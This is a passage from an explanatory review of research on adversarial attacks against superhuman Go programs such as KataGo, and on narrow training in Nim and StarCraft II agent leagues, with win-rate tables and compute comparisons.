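Wang and colleagues describe one such game in detail, in which KataGo played with 1,600 visits. Before move 10, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90%. The adversary began its doomed-looking group on move 20 and started the encirclement on move 74. KataGo could have rescued its ring at any time until move 189. The team's Go expert thought that even someone with only a few months' experience might have found the rescue. KataGo did not, and the game continued for 109 more moves with no chance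 of recovery.

KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until late in these games. The estimate then collapses, often just one move before the adversary captures the ring, so it is no use as a warning.

| KataGo's visits per move | Passing rule | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | On | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | On | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | Off | 1,000 | 97.3% |
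| 1 million | Off | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | Off | 50 | 72% |

The results without the passing rule show that the rule did not create this weakness. The last two rows are less precise. With 50 games, a win rate of 72% is compatible with a true rate between about 58% and 83%. To finish those games in a reasonable time, Wang and colleagues also split KataGo's search into many parallel threads, which makes it somewhat weaker for the same number of visits. Even so, 10 million visits takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, so more search is not a practical fix.

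Search helps because it sometimes lets KataGo detect the capture in advance. The adversary seems to have adjusted by making the capture unavoidable earlier. In a sample of wins by an older version against a KataGo with less search, KataGo's last chance to save the game came 6.4 moves before the capture, on average. In wins by the final version against 10 million visits, it came 8.4 moves before. Wang and colleagues also took five games that KataGo had lost at 1 million visits, went back to its last chance in each, and gave it 1 billion visits to find a winning move, but it picked a losing move all five times.

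Wu hypothesizes that rings confuse KataGo because information passes through the network from stone to stone, and in a ring the network has no way to detect when that information has returned to its starting point. It would then count the same liberties repeatedly and rate the group as very safe. Wang and colleagues built pairs of positions in which changing one or two stones breaks the ring but leaves every group's safety unchanged. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions completely differently. This is good evidence that the ring itself misleads the network, although it doesn't confirm the double counting.

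### A program that amateurs can beat

Wang and colleagues looked for non-transitive results to check that the adversary was not simply a better Go player. They found that the adversary beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals, but amateurs beat the adversary.

A Go novice on the team beat both adversaries in every game shown in the paper, winning by 36.5 and 65.5 points against the cyclic adversary. The team also put the cyclic adversary on a public Go server for a month, where it played over 2,300 games and finished at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

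This comparison has two small weaknesses. First, the adversary's search still used KataGo's network to predict its human opponents' moves, which must have weakened its play somewhat. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of humans would have changed the results much. Second, KataGo's superiority over professionals is partly inferred from its results against other programs and from those of another program, ELF OpenGo, which won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 players. The inference assumes that these results are transitive. That assumption fails for the adversary, but it's reasonable for programs that all play normal, strong Go. It would have to be very wrong for KataGo to be only as strong as a 17 kyu player.

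### What the attacks show about self-play

The cyclic attack shows that self-play can produce a superhuman player that still has a large gap in its defences. KataGo had this gap even after tens of millions of training games. Enthusiasts and professionals had practised and analysed games with the program since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before.

The attack is weaker evidence about the cause. Rings are very uncommon in normal play, and an agent has to prepare one for well over a hundred moves before gaining anything from it, so self-play was unlikely to find the strategy. This fits the idea that KataGo lacked practice. There is also some direct support for this explanation in the case of the passing attack. The adversary's network predicted a 98.6% chance of winning from the final positions, and the true rate was 98.8%, so a network of this general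 kind can learn to evaluate these positions if it sees them in training. But if Wu is right about rings, KataGo's design also makes them difficult to learn, and a wider range of opponents might have helped less than hoped. KataGo's developers later added ring positions to its training, which stopped the original adversary but not a retrained one.

KataGo is also an imperfect example of a *collapsed* training meta, because there is no sign that its training opponents once played the cyclic strategy and gave it up. They probably never found it. The strategy works only against players with this particular blind spot, since anyone who sees the trap can win easily. The training pool was narrow because everyone in it played good Go.

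Wang and colleagues caution that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable and suggest trying the attack on strong programs for other games. They could be right, because in Go the safety of a large group can depend on stones across the whole board, and one misjudgement can lose dozens of points at once. The robot experiments show that adversarial policies exist outside Go, but the victims in those experiments were far from superhuman.

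At about the same time, Timbers and colleagues at DeepMind attacked a second strong Go program, a replica of DeepMind's AlphaZero, whose training method KataGo follows. Their attacker also learned against a frozen victim and used the victim's policy in its search. According to Wang and colleagues, it won 90% of its games against AlphaZero without search and 65% against AlphaZero with 800 visits.

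Timbers and colleagues also checked how close their method comes to a true best response by testing it against opponents simple enough for the best response to be calculated. Against a player who chooses at random, it earned 98% of the maximum in Leduc poker, a tiny version of poker, and 90% in two-player limit Texas hold'em. The AlphaZero figures of 90% and 65% are only lower bounds.

These wins are harder to assess. The replica had never played a human or KataGo, and Wang and colleagues' estimates of its strength at 800 visits range from about the world's top 300 to slightly superhuman, depending on which other program they compare it with. A 65% win rate could also partly reflect good play, which is why the amateurs' victories are such valuable evidence about KataGo. Together, the two projects make it unlikely that KataGo was an exception among programs of its type. But the replica is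 proprietary, so Wang and colleagues could not run their own adversary against it or find out whether it shared KataGo's blind spot.

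## Why do separately built Go programs fall to the same attack?

Wang and colleagues did not have access to DeepMind's replica, but they could run their cyclic adversary against two other superhuman programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. They had trained the adversary only against KataGo and did not adapt it, so the test measured zero-shot *transfer*, the success of an unadapted attack on a new agent.

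### Exact moves and the idea behind them

| Attacker | Opponent | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | KataGo, 4,096 visits | 97.3% of 1,000 games |
| Adversary | Leela Zero, up to 40,000 visits | 6.1% (8 of 132) |
| Adversary | ELF OpenGo, 80,000 rollouts (roughly, visits) | 3.5% (5 of 142) |
| Human expert | JBXKata005, a top-ranked KataGo bot | 93% (14 of 15) |

Win rates of 3.5% and 6.1% are low for an attack, but far higher than expected from a player that most amateurs can beat. One of the attack's developers, commenting on the explainer *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* (2023), calculates that someone who won 3.5% of their games against the world's top-ranked human would be among the best 250 players. The adversary also won these games by capturing rings, so Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo share KataGo's weakness.

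The human expert was Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, who learned the attack from the adversary's game records and then played without a computer's help. Pelrine won after giving JBXKata005 nine extra stones at the start, enough for a professional to beat almost anyone. But JBXKata005 is a customised version of KataGo, so these games are not evidence about separately built programs.

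Pelrine's win against Leela Zero at 100,000 visits is better evidence. Wang and colleagues report that other people have since used the attack against Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt, though they give no win rates. The early evidence for Golaxy, a Chinese program, was only a video in which it misjudged ring positions. *Vision transformer*, a later page on the project's website, lists Golaxy among the programs vulnerable to cyclic attacks.

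The adversary probably did badly against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo because it had learned KataGo's usual moves as well as its weakness. Its search still used KataGo's network to predict replies, so its plans kept failing when the other programs replied differently. A person who understands the attack can adjust to a different opponent and build the ring somewhere else. The adversary's results therefore measure how well its exact play transfers, and a developer who relied on them might wrongly conclude that Leela Zero was almost immune.

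A more direct test is to give a program a position that already contains a ring and check its evaluation. Wu, KataGo's developer, did this with Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, another independent replication of AlphaZero. All three misjudged the positions as badly as KataGo did.

An adversary's exact moves transfer poorly even between versions of KataGo. As the passing adversary trained against the latest network, its win rate against an older and weaker one fell to about 22%. Early in its training, the cyclic adversary could beat a very early network but did badly against later ones. By the end of training, this had reversed. Wang and colleagues conclude that different checkpoints (versions saved during training) have their own weaknesses.

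However, a program can have the weakness even if the attack fails against it. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained an adversary that gets a 2023 version of KataGo to give away two stones at a ruinous moment. The adversary never beat a 2022 version, even one that searched with only 4 visits. Yet Wu found that older networks misjudged the same kind of position, so the adversary probably couldn't steer the older program into it.

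### A shared recipe more than shared opponents

KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo all follow AlphaZero's recipe, in which a network learns from self-play to predict the moves its search selects and the winner of each game. FineArt and Golaxy are closed-source, but Tseng and colleagues think they probably use the same design principles. These programs learned mostly from their own games, so the cyclic weakness seems to come from their shared recipe rather than from shared opponents.

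Leela Zero is only partly separate from ELF OpenGo. From 2018, Leela Zero's training data also included games that ELF OpenGo's released network had played against itself. The two programs don't count as independent cases, because Leela Zero may have inherited the weakness from those games.

The argument for a shared recipe doesn't depend on these two programs, though, because Tseng and colleagues found the same weakness in two new programs, one with a new type of network and the other a conventional control. They trained both from scratch using only the programs' own games, so neither had played KataGo or learned from its games.

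This means programs can share the weakness without any contact between them. It doesn't show which part of the training recipe causes it, and narrow practice remains a possible cause because the recipe includes self-play.

### Do convolutional networks misjudge rings?

Wu's explanation, that the network counts a ring's liberties more than once, relies on the fact that KataGo and the other programs use convolutional networks. Each layer of such a network passes information only between neighbouring points on the board. A simple way for the network to count a group's liberties is to pass a running total from stone to stone. If a stone receives a total of 3 from the east and has one more liberty of its own, it passes 4 to the west.

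This works when the group is a line or branches like a tree. In a ring, the network counts the same liberties again each time the total goes around, so 8 might look like 16 or 24. To avoid this, the network would have to track which liberties it had already counted, which is harder to learn.

Training puts little pressure on the network to learn anything beyond the simple rule, which is almost always good enough. Wu estimates, in the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than 0.1% of games. Small rings, such as the stones around a single empty point, are common and cause no trouble. Wu was more than 70% confident that convolution combined with scarce data was the main reason for the weakness.

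Tseng and colleagues tested the role of convolution by training a program with a vision transformer. Each layer of a vision transformer can relate any part of the board to any other, so information doesn't have to travel from stone to stone. Training took 563 GPU-days. At 65,536 visits the program won two of three games against professionals, and Tseng and colleagues estimate that it plays at about the level of the best humans.

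The original cyclic adversary beat the transformer program in 2.5% of games when the program used 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained the adversary against the program for another 409 GPU-days. The adapted adversary won 78% of games when the program used 65,536 visits, 128 times as many. Pelrine also beat the program at that setting, and this was the easiest of the human attacks in the study.

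The transformer had only 16 layers, which may be too few to follow a large ring. To test this, Tseng and colleagues built a position on a smaller, 11 × 11 board, where there is less to follow. Black was winning, but at 512 visits the program estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9% on average. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%, which was about right. With 2,048 visits the program judged the ring correctly, so search can sometimes correct the network's mistake. Tseng and colleagues still don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the weakness.

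They say the hypothesis that convolution causes the weakness is disproved, which is fair if the hypothesis is that only convolutional networks have it. But the experiment doesn't rule out the other half of Wu's explanation, the scarcity of rings. A transformer can also learn a rule that fails on rings if they almost never appear in its training, and Wu had said before the experiment that a transformer might or might not have the weakness. Convolution may still make the problem slightly worse, since the convolutional control program became vulnerable at a lower playing strength than the transformer.

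### Does self-play give too little practice?

Tseng and colleagues suggest self-play as a likely remaining cause. Playing an opponent with the same strength and way of reasoning may discourage exploration. The program can then settle on a way of judging groups that its games never show to be wrong.

Several findings fit this explanation. In both new programs, the weakness appeared early in training and showed no sign of shrinking as more self-play made them stronger.

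The transformer program seems to share a second weakness with early versions of KataGo. It lost one of its games against professionals after misplaying a complicated opening called the Flying Dagger. Wu had corrected this weakness in KataGo by starting some training games from positions in that opening, but Tseng and colleagues had not included those positions. It was only one game, but it suggests that reusing a training method can reproduce its weaknesses, and that training on the relevant positions can correct some of them.

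The cyclic adversary is a small convolutional network that learned by much the same method as KataGo, but it played against KataGo instead of itself. It learned to judge rings well enough to win with them. But in four of the ten losses that Wang and colleagues examined, it had missed a chance to capture the ring. They attribute some of these mistakes to the adversary's poor predictions of KataGo's search, but suspect that it may also misjudge some rings.

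Nobody has changed the training opponents while keeping the rest of the training the same. More varied opponents might not have helped if they all played good Go. Large rings are rare in human games too, and Wu says a notable one comes up in top professional play only every few years. A network that learned from human games might therefore have the same weakness. Yet human players, who also get little practice with rings, easily see the danger.

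### Is the problem neural networks in general?

A person who understands liberties can count them in an unfamiliar shape. Neural networks may be worse at extending a rule to unfamiliar cases, regardless of their opponents. Some of the best evidence comes from a much simpler game.

In Nim, two players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The winning strategy is to write the heap sizes in binary and leave an even number of 1s in every column. For example, heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 are 0001, 0011, 0101, 0111 and 1001. The first and last columns each contain an odd number of 1s, and removing the whole heap of 9 makes every column even. The strategy depends on *parity*, whether a number is odd or even. Parity is hard to learn from partial patterns because changing a single digit reverses the answer.

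In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained AlphaZero-style agents on Nim and measured how often the agents' networks correctly predicted whether the player to move could force a win.

| Heaps at the start | Possible positions | Accuracy of the network's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | just over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | about 50%, no better than guessing |

The agents' ratings against their own earlier versions generally rose during training, though the rating on seven heaps eventually levelled off. In a Queen Mary University of London statement, Riis describes such agents as "becoming competitive while missing optimal moves across many positions."

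Even the five-heap agent had severe blind spots. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to take 7 from the largest heap. The network gave 97.4% of its initial preference to taking 8. The agent then ran more than 4 million search simulations, over a thousand times the number of positions in the game, and about nine of them tried the winning move.

Zhou and Riis ran two controlled experiments on the five-heap game to find the cause. In one, they kept the self-play method but replaced the network with a table that stored a separate entry for each position. The table identified the best move about twice as often as the network did. In the other, they kept the network but gave each player their own heaps, so that parity no longer mattered and the best strategy was always to take one counter. The agent learned this within ten rounds of training. Zhou and Riis conclude that the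 main problem is the network's difficulty with parity, not self-play.

The table experiment is the stronger evidence, because it changes only how the agent stores what it learns. The other experiment replaces Nim with a much easier game, which the agent might have learned quickly for other reasons.

*Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* (Riis, 2024) trained networks without self-play, on a million examples of correct moves in a 20-heap game. A network that saw only the current position still did badly. Another that also saw the position before the opponent's last move learned the task, because it only had to work out what had changed and restore the balance. Since the first network did not train against opponents, its failure cannot be due to their being too narrow.

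Riis also proves that a simplified class of networks cannot calculate parity on boards of every size, but warns that this doesn't explain why ordinary networks fail in training.

Zhou and Riis's study of Nim shows that an agent can miss a simple rule even with plenty of relevant examples. It is weaker evidence about Go, where judging a ring does not depend on parity. KataGo's judgement of rings also improved after its training included more of them, so the task is at least partly learnable. Zhou and Riis did not set out to compare the mistakes of separately trained agents, so their study is more useful for explaining blind spots than for showing that agents share them.

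### An experiment to separate the explanations

Convolution cannot be the whole explanation, but the others remain possible and may act together. Self-play may make rings of stones rare in training, and neural networks may learn the wrong rule from the few examples available. To separate these causes, researchers could train several programs from scratch with the same network architecture and search algorithm but different sets of Go games. They would then train a new adversary against each program, with equal computing power, and see which programs withstand attack.

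| Training games | If narrow self-play is the cause | If rings are too rare in all good play | If networks fail even with practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| Games between many different strong players | Resistant | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| Self-play that often starts from ring positions | Resistant | Resistant | Vulnerable to new kinds of ring |

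This would take relatively little compute. Tseng and colleagues trained their conventional control program in only 121 GPU-days, less than 1% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it already had the weakness. A first step that needs even less compute would be to test existing networks that learned from human games on ring positions. If they also misjudge the positions, the weakness does not require self-play.

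Wu tried something close to the last row by adding ring positions to KataGo's training, and new adversaries still beat it. This is some evidence that practice alone is not enough. But only a few tenths of a percent of the training games began from ring positions, and KataGo had already learned to misjudge them over years of training.

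## Does training against known attacks remove the weakness?

Training KataGo against a known attack stops that attack, but new versions of it have kept working. The evidence comes from KataGo's training since late 2022 and from an experiment in which Tseng and colleagues trained attackers and defenders in turn.

### KataGo practises with rings

In December 2022, Wu set 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games to start from handwritten positions based on the cyclic attack. Go players online then found other rings that KataGo misjudged. Wu added some of these, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent. KataGo plays both sides in these games, so they widen the range of positions it trains on but not the range of opponents.

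At first the defence seemed to work. *Early adversarial training*, a page on the attack project's website, reports that KataGo's May 2023 network beat the original adversary in 94.1% of 2,000 games, even without search. But when Wang and colleagues resumed training the adversary against this network, the adversary began to win again. It still captured rings, but now built them at the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner.

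Tseng and colleagues repeated this with two later networks. They trained each new adversary starting from an earlier one, and the table includes only the extra training.

| KataGo network | Adversary's extra training | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | Adversary's wins with more search |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 (no ring practice) | None | 97% | 72% at 10 million visits |
| May 2023 | 1,155 GPU-days | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 visits |
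| December 2023 | 1,098 GPU-days | 65% | 27% at 65,536 visits |
| May 2024 | 293 GPU-days | 75% | 56% at 65,536 visits |

Each network faced a different adversary, so the rising win rates since 2023 don't mean that KataGo was getting worse. In February 2024, Wu added positions from the adversary that had beaten the December network to KataGo's training data. By May, that adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained a new adversary, which built larger, longer rings. It also beat the December network more often than the previous adversary had (35% of games, up from 27%, at 65,536 visits). KataGo was therefore already vulnerable to larger rings before the February update, but the previous adversary had not learned to build them.

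Training against known attacks seems to have blocked some of them. The adversary trained against the December network almost always built the same shape inside the ring, perhaps because few others still worked. The attack was also hard for a person to copy. According to *Positional adversarial training*, another page on the website, Kellin Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December network this way at 512 visits. With a larger ring, Pelrine won on the third attempt at 4,096 visits, though by then Pelrine had more experience.

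### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues also looked for weaknesses that did not involve rings. They took a version of the original adversary from before it had learned to build rings and trained it against the December 2023 network. It won 91% of games at 512 visits, with 6% as much training compute as KataGo.

The attack relies on the superko rule, which forbids a move that would recreate an earlier position of the whole board. KataGo adds a stone to one that is already exposed, and the adversary captures both. The rule then stops KataGo from taking back the stone that captured them, because this would recreate the position from before KataGo added its stone. The adversary uses the extra turn to rescue a group that should have died.

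In one game on the website, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. From move 206 it repeatedly offered the adversary two stones, which did no harm at first. But an offer at move 344 let the adversary save a large group, and another at move 366 decided the game.

Wu explains the mistake in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a 2024 summary of the research. The exact version of the superko rule almost never matters in Go, and the shape the adversary uses is fairly common and usually harmless. KataGo's network receives the rule as an input, but when Wu changed the rule in these positions, its predictions stayed the same. The network seems to have learned that the shape is safe without learning when it isn't.

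So a blind spot can involve a familiar shape in unusual circumstances, as well as a shape that self-play rarely produces. The gift is easier to correct than the ring, because KataGo only needs to look two or three moves ahead, and the attack is much less effective when KataGo searches more. After Wu added gift positions to the training, the adversary lost all 200 games against the May 2024 network. Tseng and colleagues did not retrain the adversary against that network, so a variant might still work.

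### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's official training includes few ring positions, partly because KataGo is mainly meant to play ordinary Go well. Tseng and colleagues tried a more intensive defence called iterated adversarial training. They began with the June 2022 network as the defender and the original cyclic adversary as the attacker, then trained each in turn for nine rounds.

In each round, the defender played 82% of its training games against itself and 18% against a frozen copy of the latest adversary. Once its win rate against that adversary levelled off, the researchers froze the defender and resumed the adversary's training against it. They gave the defender more search as the adversary improved, and stopped when the adversary won often enough or had used up its computing budget.

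The 18% share was a compromise, because in trial runs, training on more data from games against an adversary often made the defender much weaker at ordinary Go. Even at 18%, the defender lost some strength. When both used 4,096 visits, the original network won 66% of its games against the ninth defender.

The researchers then played every adversary against every defender. The resulting grid of win rates has a fairly simple pattern when the defender uses at least 16 visits:

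| The adversary plays | Usual winner |
|---|---|
| A defender from an earlier round | Adversary |
| The defender from its own round | Adversary, except in rounds 5, 6 and 8 |
| A defender from a later round | Defender |

Neither side cycled the way self-play does in the disc game. A new defender could still beat the old adversaries, probably because its training data included games from every earlier round. With 256 visits, each defender soon won more than 95% of games against the adversary it was training against, but few reached 100%, even though the adversary plays most of the game badly.

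The ninth defender beat all the adversaries from earlier rounds, but the ninth adversary won 59% of games against it at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. That adversary's training had built on the previous eight, an advantage an outside attacker would not have, so Tseng and colleagues also trained two adversaries that had never played the intermediate defenders.

| Adversary | Starting point | Wins at 512 visits | Wins at 4,096 visits |
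|---|---|---|---|
| "Atari" adversary | Original adversary before it built rings | 81% | 4% |
| "Stall" adversary | Finished original adversary | 91% | 5% |

The first of these took 1,401 GPU-days to train, just under 5% of the compute used for the ninth defender. It leaves many of its own stones open to immediate capture (*atari* in Go) while it surrounds a long ring. It then threatens to cut the ring, and the defender responds by filling the ring's last liberty, a disaster that almost any other move would avoid.

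The ninth adversary's 42% win rate shows that strategies that worked against deep search still existed, even though it had trained only against a defender with up to 512 visits. The low win rates at 4,096 visits could mean that nine rounds of practice had made the defender hard to beat when it searches more, since both adversaries had stopped improving by then. But the original adversary had also stalled before it found a strategy that worked against deep search.

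### Why the defence did not generalise

Every adversary in the nine rounds used a ring, as did both newly trained adversaries. They differed in details such as the ring's size and contents. In round 2, the adversary put a very large group inside the ring. In rounds 4 to 6, the group was small and sat at the edge of the adversary's own territory. By round 9, the group was a compact diamond.

Tseng and colleagues note that these differences hardly matter to a person. Someone who understood one attack would almost certainly know how to stop the others, usually by capturing the group inside the ring before the ring is captured. The defender learned to handle each variant but remained vulnerable to the next.

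According to Wu's comment, there are too many kinds of ring fight. They differ in the size of the ring, how firmly its stones connect, how many liberties each group has, and much else. Even ten such features with two possibilities each would give 1,024 combinations. An adversary that finds one winning combination has little reason to look for others, so nine adversaries would show the defender only a small fraction of them.

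The defender's training meta was therefore still narrow, with one specialist added to the usual self-play in each round. The nine specialists may also have been less varied than nine adversaries trained separately, because each continued training from the previous one.

The network is probably part of the problem too. Ordinary fights between large groups also come in a huge number of combinations, and KataGo handles most of those well. Wu thinks the network doesn't generalize well enough from these fights to rings. If so, a developer has to provide far more examples than a person would need.

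This experiment doesn't show how many examples would be enough. The nine rounds of defence together took 282 GPU-days, only 1.3% of the compute used to train the June 2022 network. They also started from a network that already misjudged rings. A program trained on many kinds of ring from the start might do better.

### What attack and defence cost

Fixing a known weakness took much less compute than finding a new one. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days, 18 times as much as training the defenders. The difference was largest in round 4, where the defender needed 8 GPU-days and the adversary 1,195. The researchers think a better training schedule could have saved 420 of the adversary's GPU-days, but finding the attack would still have taken far more compute than training the defender against it.

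This is encouraging for a developer who learns about an attack before anyone uses it. But a developer who wants to find attacks in advance must also spend compute searching for them, while an attacker needs only one that works. The adversaries that beat the defended networks took between 5% and 26% as much compute as those networks, including the compute for earlier adversaries they were built on. With an existing adversary to start from, beating the May 2024 network took only 293 more GPU-days, less than 1% of the compute used to train that network.

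Whether the defences made attacks require more compute depends on how much the victim searches. Against the ninth defender at 256 visits, the "atari" adversary won over 60% of games after about 500 GPU-days. The original adversary needed more training to do as well against an undefended KataGo. At 4,096 visits, the undefended network lost 97% of games to an adversary trained for 2,223 GPU-days, while the "atari" and "stall" adversaries won almost no games after a similar or smaller amount of training. This suggests that the defence helped mainly by making search more likely to find the right move.

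Tseng and colleagues conclude that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust. Their results make this plausible for attacks that resemble those in the collection. The gift attack is a reason to doubt full robustness, because practice with rings did not protect KataGo from it.

### A hybrid network and KataGo since 2024

A better network might need fewer examples. Replacing convolution with a vision transformer did not remove the weakness, but Ju, Wu (not KataGo's developer) and colleagues combined the two in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024). Their network, ResTNet, has seven convolutional blocks and three transformer blocks. They trained it and a purely convolutional ten-block network on the same million games between strong human players.

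To test the networks, Ju and colleagues took 24 positions with rings from the original adversary's games against KataGo. Each network played the adversary 30 times from each position.

| Network | Losses to the adversary | Average squared error in judging the rings |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 70.4% | 2.58 |
| ResTNet | 23.9% | 1.07 |

ResTNet's errors were still large. For each stone, a network predicts which player will own that point at the end of the game, on a scale from −1 to 1. A network that always answered 0, meaning that either player was equally likely to own the point, would have an average squared error of 1. The convolutional network was therefore often confident and wrong, while ResTNet did about as well as a network that always answered 0. That was enough to avoid many losses, perhaps because ResTNet no longer treated a ring in danger as safe.

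This test was also easier than the ones KataGo failed, because Ju and colleagues did not retrain the adversary against ResTNet. Retrained adversaries defeated the other defences.

The convolutional network learned from human games and never played against itself, yet it misjudged rings badly, so self-play is not necessary for the weakness. The cause may be that rings are too rare in all good play, or that networks have trouble learning about them. Self-play may still have made KataGo's weakness worse.

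KataGo has changed a good deal since May 2024. According to its *Extra Networks* page, training to correct particular blind spots continued through 2025. In an undated Go Magic interview, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu said that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it once misjudged. But he called the underlying problem unsolved, because some combination of a large enough ring and unusual surroundings will still fool the network.

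In July 2026, KataGo released its first official version to support transformer networks, which are stronger than its earlier networks, and the main training run began switching to them in August. No one seems to have publicly tested these networks against a newly trained adversary. The project calculates its published strength ratings from games between KataGo networks, so a blind spot that all of those networks share and none exploits would not affect the ratings.

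## How did StarCraft II agents become narrow, and what widened their play?

KataGo's training meta was narrow, but it probably never shrank. StarCraft II has clearer examples of collapse. Researchers usually first train StarCraft II agents to imitate human games, so the agents can play many strategies at first. Later training can make them lose most of these strategies.

### Why the game invites narrow play

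StarCraft II is a video game in which two players each start with a small base and a few workers. They gather resources, put up buildings, train armies and try to destroy each other's buildings. Each player chooses one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), each with its own units. A typical game takes about ten minutes.

Players see only the parts of the map near their own units and buildings, so they have to send out scouts to learn what the opponent is building. An agent whose opponents always build the same army gains little from scouting and may never learn to do it well.

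Scouting matters because unit types counter one another in cycles. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), which introduces the company's StarCraft II program, gives the example of Void Rays, Stalkers and Immortals, three Protoss units that work like rock, paper and scissors.

Good strategies are also hard to discover by chance. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues estimate in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019) that AlphaStar has about 10^26 possible choices at each step, and a game takes thousands of actions. They give the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it builds aircraft and uses them badly, it does worse than before, so training discourages it from building them.

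DeepMind describes how this becomes a vicious cycle. In the A, B, C example, each strategy had a fixed strength, but in StarCraft II a strategy's strength depends on how well the agent carries it out. Some strategies are easier to improve, so the agent uses them more and gets better at them. The neglected ones then look steadily worse, even if they would be just as good with equal practice.

### AlphaStar's league

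AlphaStar first learned to imitate human players by training on 971,000 recorded games. Imitation alone put it above 84% of ranked human players. It then trained for 44 days in a league, a population of agents that included some whose only purpose was to find the others' weaknesses.

| Agent | Number | Opponents | Returns to the imitation agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3 | Current main agents (35% of games), all past players (50%), and past players that have become a problem (15%) | Never |
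| Main exploiter | 3 | Current main agents, or older versions of them while it is still too weak | About once a day |
| League exploiter | 6 | All past players | About every two days, on average |

The main agents are the ones DeepMind tested against people. DeepMind regularly added frozen copies of all the agents to the league, which had almost 900 players by the end. League exploiters look for strategies that no player in the league can beat, even if those strategies have weaknesses of their own. Vinyals and colleagues call these "global blind spots", which is close to the definition of a correlated blind spot.

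A new exploiter would make little difference if main agents drew their opponents evenly from 900 players. The league therefore favours opponents that the agent tends to lose to. If x is the agent's probability of beating a given opponent, that opponent's chance of being drawn is proportional to

f(x) = (1 − x)^p

where p is a positive number that sets how strongly the draw favours difficult opponents. Suppose an agent beats 899 players 95% of the time but beats one exploiter only 10% of the time. An even draw would pick the exploiter in 0.1% of games. With p = 1 the share is about 2%, and with p = 2 it is about 26%.

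The league also pulls its agents towards human play. They all start as copies of the imitation agent, and training penalises them when their choices drift from that agent's. Main agents sometimes earn extra reward for following the opening of a randomly chosen human game, so they keep practising openings they might otherwise drop.

### Exploiters and human data compared

Vinyals and colleagues ran shorter experiments with Protoss agents on a single map to find out which parts of the training mattered. Each row of the table adds one element to the row above it, except that the imitation agent in the second row had no reinforcement learning.

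| Training | Elo rating | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 | |
| Imitation of human games only | 936 | |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 | |
| With a penalty for departing from human play | 1,400 | |
| With rewards for following human openings | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

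The Elo rating estimates the main agent's strength from its results against a fixed set of test opponents. A bot that never acts is rated 0 and the weakest built-in bot in the test 418, so the agent trained without human data had barely learned to play.

Relative population performance is the expected result when two leagues play each other, each using the mixture of its agents that does best against the other. A league of only rock players would score near 0% against a league that also had paper, however well its members played rock. The rise from 6% to 62% therefore suggests that exploiters let the league counter strategies it could not handle before.

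Human data, through the penalty and the openings together, added 520 points to the main agent's rating, compared with 284 from the two kinds of exploiter. Starting from human play was not enough, since reinforcement learning without the continuing pull towards it added only 84 points to imitation. This fits the vicious cycle that DeepMind describes, although the pull may also have helped by making each strategy easier to learn.

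The test may have overstated how much training with exploiters helped. 20 of the 57 test opponents were league exploiters from AlphaStar's full training run, and an agent that had practised against league exploiters may have found them familiar.

A related experiment compared ways of choosing opponents. Agents that played only their current selves reached a rating of 1,519, almost as high as the 1,540 for agents that played a mixture of current and past opponents. But the self-play agents had forgotten more, winning an average of 46% of games against their toughest past version, compared with 71% for the mixture. Drawing opponents evenly from all past versions prevented most of the forgetting but produced a rating of only 1,143, probably because many of those opponents were too weak.

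### A league that collapsed anyway

In *TStarBot-X*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) at the Chinese company Tencent rebuilt AlphaStar's league with far less computing power. Their system produced training data at about 1/73 of AlphaStar's rate, and they trained only Zerg agents against other Zerg agents on one map.

In each of several runs of this league, the main agent settled within days on one of two early attacks, either the Zergling Rush, which uses small fighters that take few resources to build, or the Roach Push, which uses sturdier ones. The rest of the league built few other kinds of unit. The agents had started by imitating people who used many more strategies, so this was a collapse and not just a failure to discover anything new.

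The league had both kinds of exploiter, but they were too weak to help. Training each exploiter for as many steps as in AlphaStar would have taken more than ten days between restarts. With fewer steps, exploiters that were repeatedly reset to the imitation agent could not catch up with a main agent that never restarted. The main agent therefore faced little pressure to learn anything beyond its usual attack.

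To widen the league, Han and colleagues started the exploiters from six different agents. They made these by training the imitation agent further on six separate sets of human games, each featuring a particular unit or strategy, such as flying Mutalisks or an early attack with workers. Training then kept each exploiter close to its original style. Where possible, exploiters also continued from an earlier version that still won 20–50% of its games against the main agent, rather than restarting every time.

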